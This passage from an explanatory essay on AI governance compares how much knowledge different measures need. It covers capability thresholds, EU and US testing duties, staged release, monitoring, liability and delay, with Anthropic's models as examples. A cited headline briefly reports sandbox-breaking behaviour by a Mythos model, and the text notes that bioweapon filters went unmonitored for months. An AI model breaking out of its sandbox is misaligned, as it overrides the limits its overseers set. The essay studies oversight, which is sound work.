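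For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from another exercise with expert teams. No team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Zvi agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it, and doubts that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in capability beforehand. If a company doesn't set that score in advance, it can keep explaining away small increases until the model is well past the level it once considered dangerous.

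Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research avoids part of this problem because it applies when the company either observes or expects a certain acceleration. This works like a safety margin, since the company doesn't have to wait for a test to detect the capability. Zvi reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

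### Testing duties in Europe and the United States

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Developers must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can meet these requirements without listing every capability or proving that a particular one is absent.

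The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, so it doesn't rely on tests to decide which models to cover, either. A regulator can check that number without knowing what the model can do, but it is a crude guide to capabilities, since scaffolding and better training methods can add them with little extra computation.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code asks them to build a safety margin into their risk decisions to allow for later improvements in a model and for tests that failed to bring out its best performance. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework that covers the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

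In the United States, by contrast, a June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. Thirty days is long enough for twelve consecutive 60-hour projects like the attack on HAWK, but users will have years to work with the models.

The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June Anthropic suspended access to its two newest models after a government directive on export controls, as Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records. It restored access on 1 July. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. Anthropic could suspend access only because the models ran on computers that it or its partners controlled.

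### What each measure needs to know

The measures that CFG and others propose need different kinds of knowledge:

| Measure | What someone has to know | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Whether problems with early users predict problems with later ones | Works only before publication |
| Monitoring in use | What dangerous use looks like | The developer can't do it |
| Incident reporting | That a harm occurred and a model contributed | Possible, but nobody can withdraw the model |
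| Liability | Who caused the harm, and how large it was | Harder, because many people may have modified the model |
| Hardware controls | Who has large amounts of computing power | Can limit heavy use and further training |
| Restraint | Roughly which capabilities may come next | Works only before publication |

Mythos Preview is an example of staged release. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access because of the model's hacking skill. Anthropic's biology thresholds don't seem to have been the reason, since hugobowne's summary of the system card, *Section 1*, lists the risk from new biological or chemical weapons as low even with a public release. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with stricter filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85%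 in August because the filters were stopping too many harmless requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further cut of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

A developer can learn a lot about a system by giving vetted organisations access to it, even without a complete list of its capabilities. But these organisations are a poor sample of the public, because they are unlikely to try what a criminal would try.

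Monitoring can find capabilities and uses that nobody tested for. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts involving biology. But monitoring works only while it is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. A safety case that relied on the filters would have been wrong during that time, even if they had passed every test.

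Incident reporting needs even less foresight, because people only have to notice that something has gone wrong. It works best for harms that start small and happen often, but the report comes too late if the first incident is an epidemic.

Liability gives developers, who know more about their models than anyone outside, a reason to look for dangers that regulators haven't thought of. But a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, it bears at most a tenth of the cost, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst cases. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers would have to estimate the risk without knowing everything the model can do.

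A developer can try to limit a single capability by not training for it. Zvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on hacking tasks, and that the model was worse than Mythos 5 at combining many security flaws into one attack. It was still closer to Mythos 5 than to the older Opus 4.8, and Zvi expects the approach to stop working before long. Leaving out the obvious training does not reliably prevent a capability, since Mythos Preview had learned to hack without training on security tasks.

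A developer can also slow or delay a release, and Anthropic has called for "pacing the frontier" in this sense. Delay requires the least knowledge about any particular model, but it is certain to keep a useful product from people while the danger remains uncertain.

The case for delay is strongest when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because publication can't be undone. If the developer first offers the model through its own service for a year, it can see what users manage to do with it and still publish the weights afterwards.
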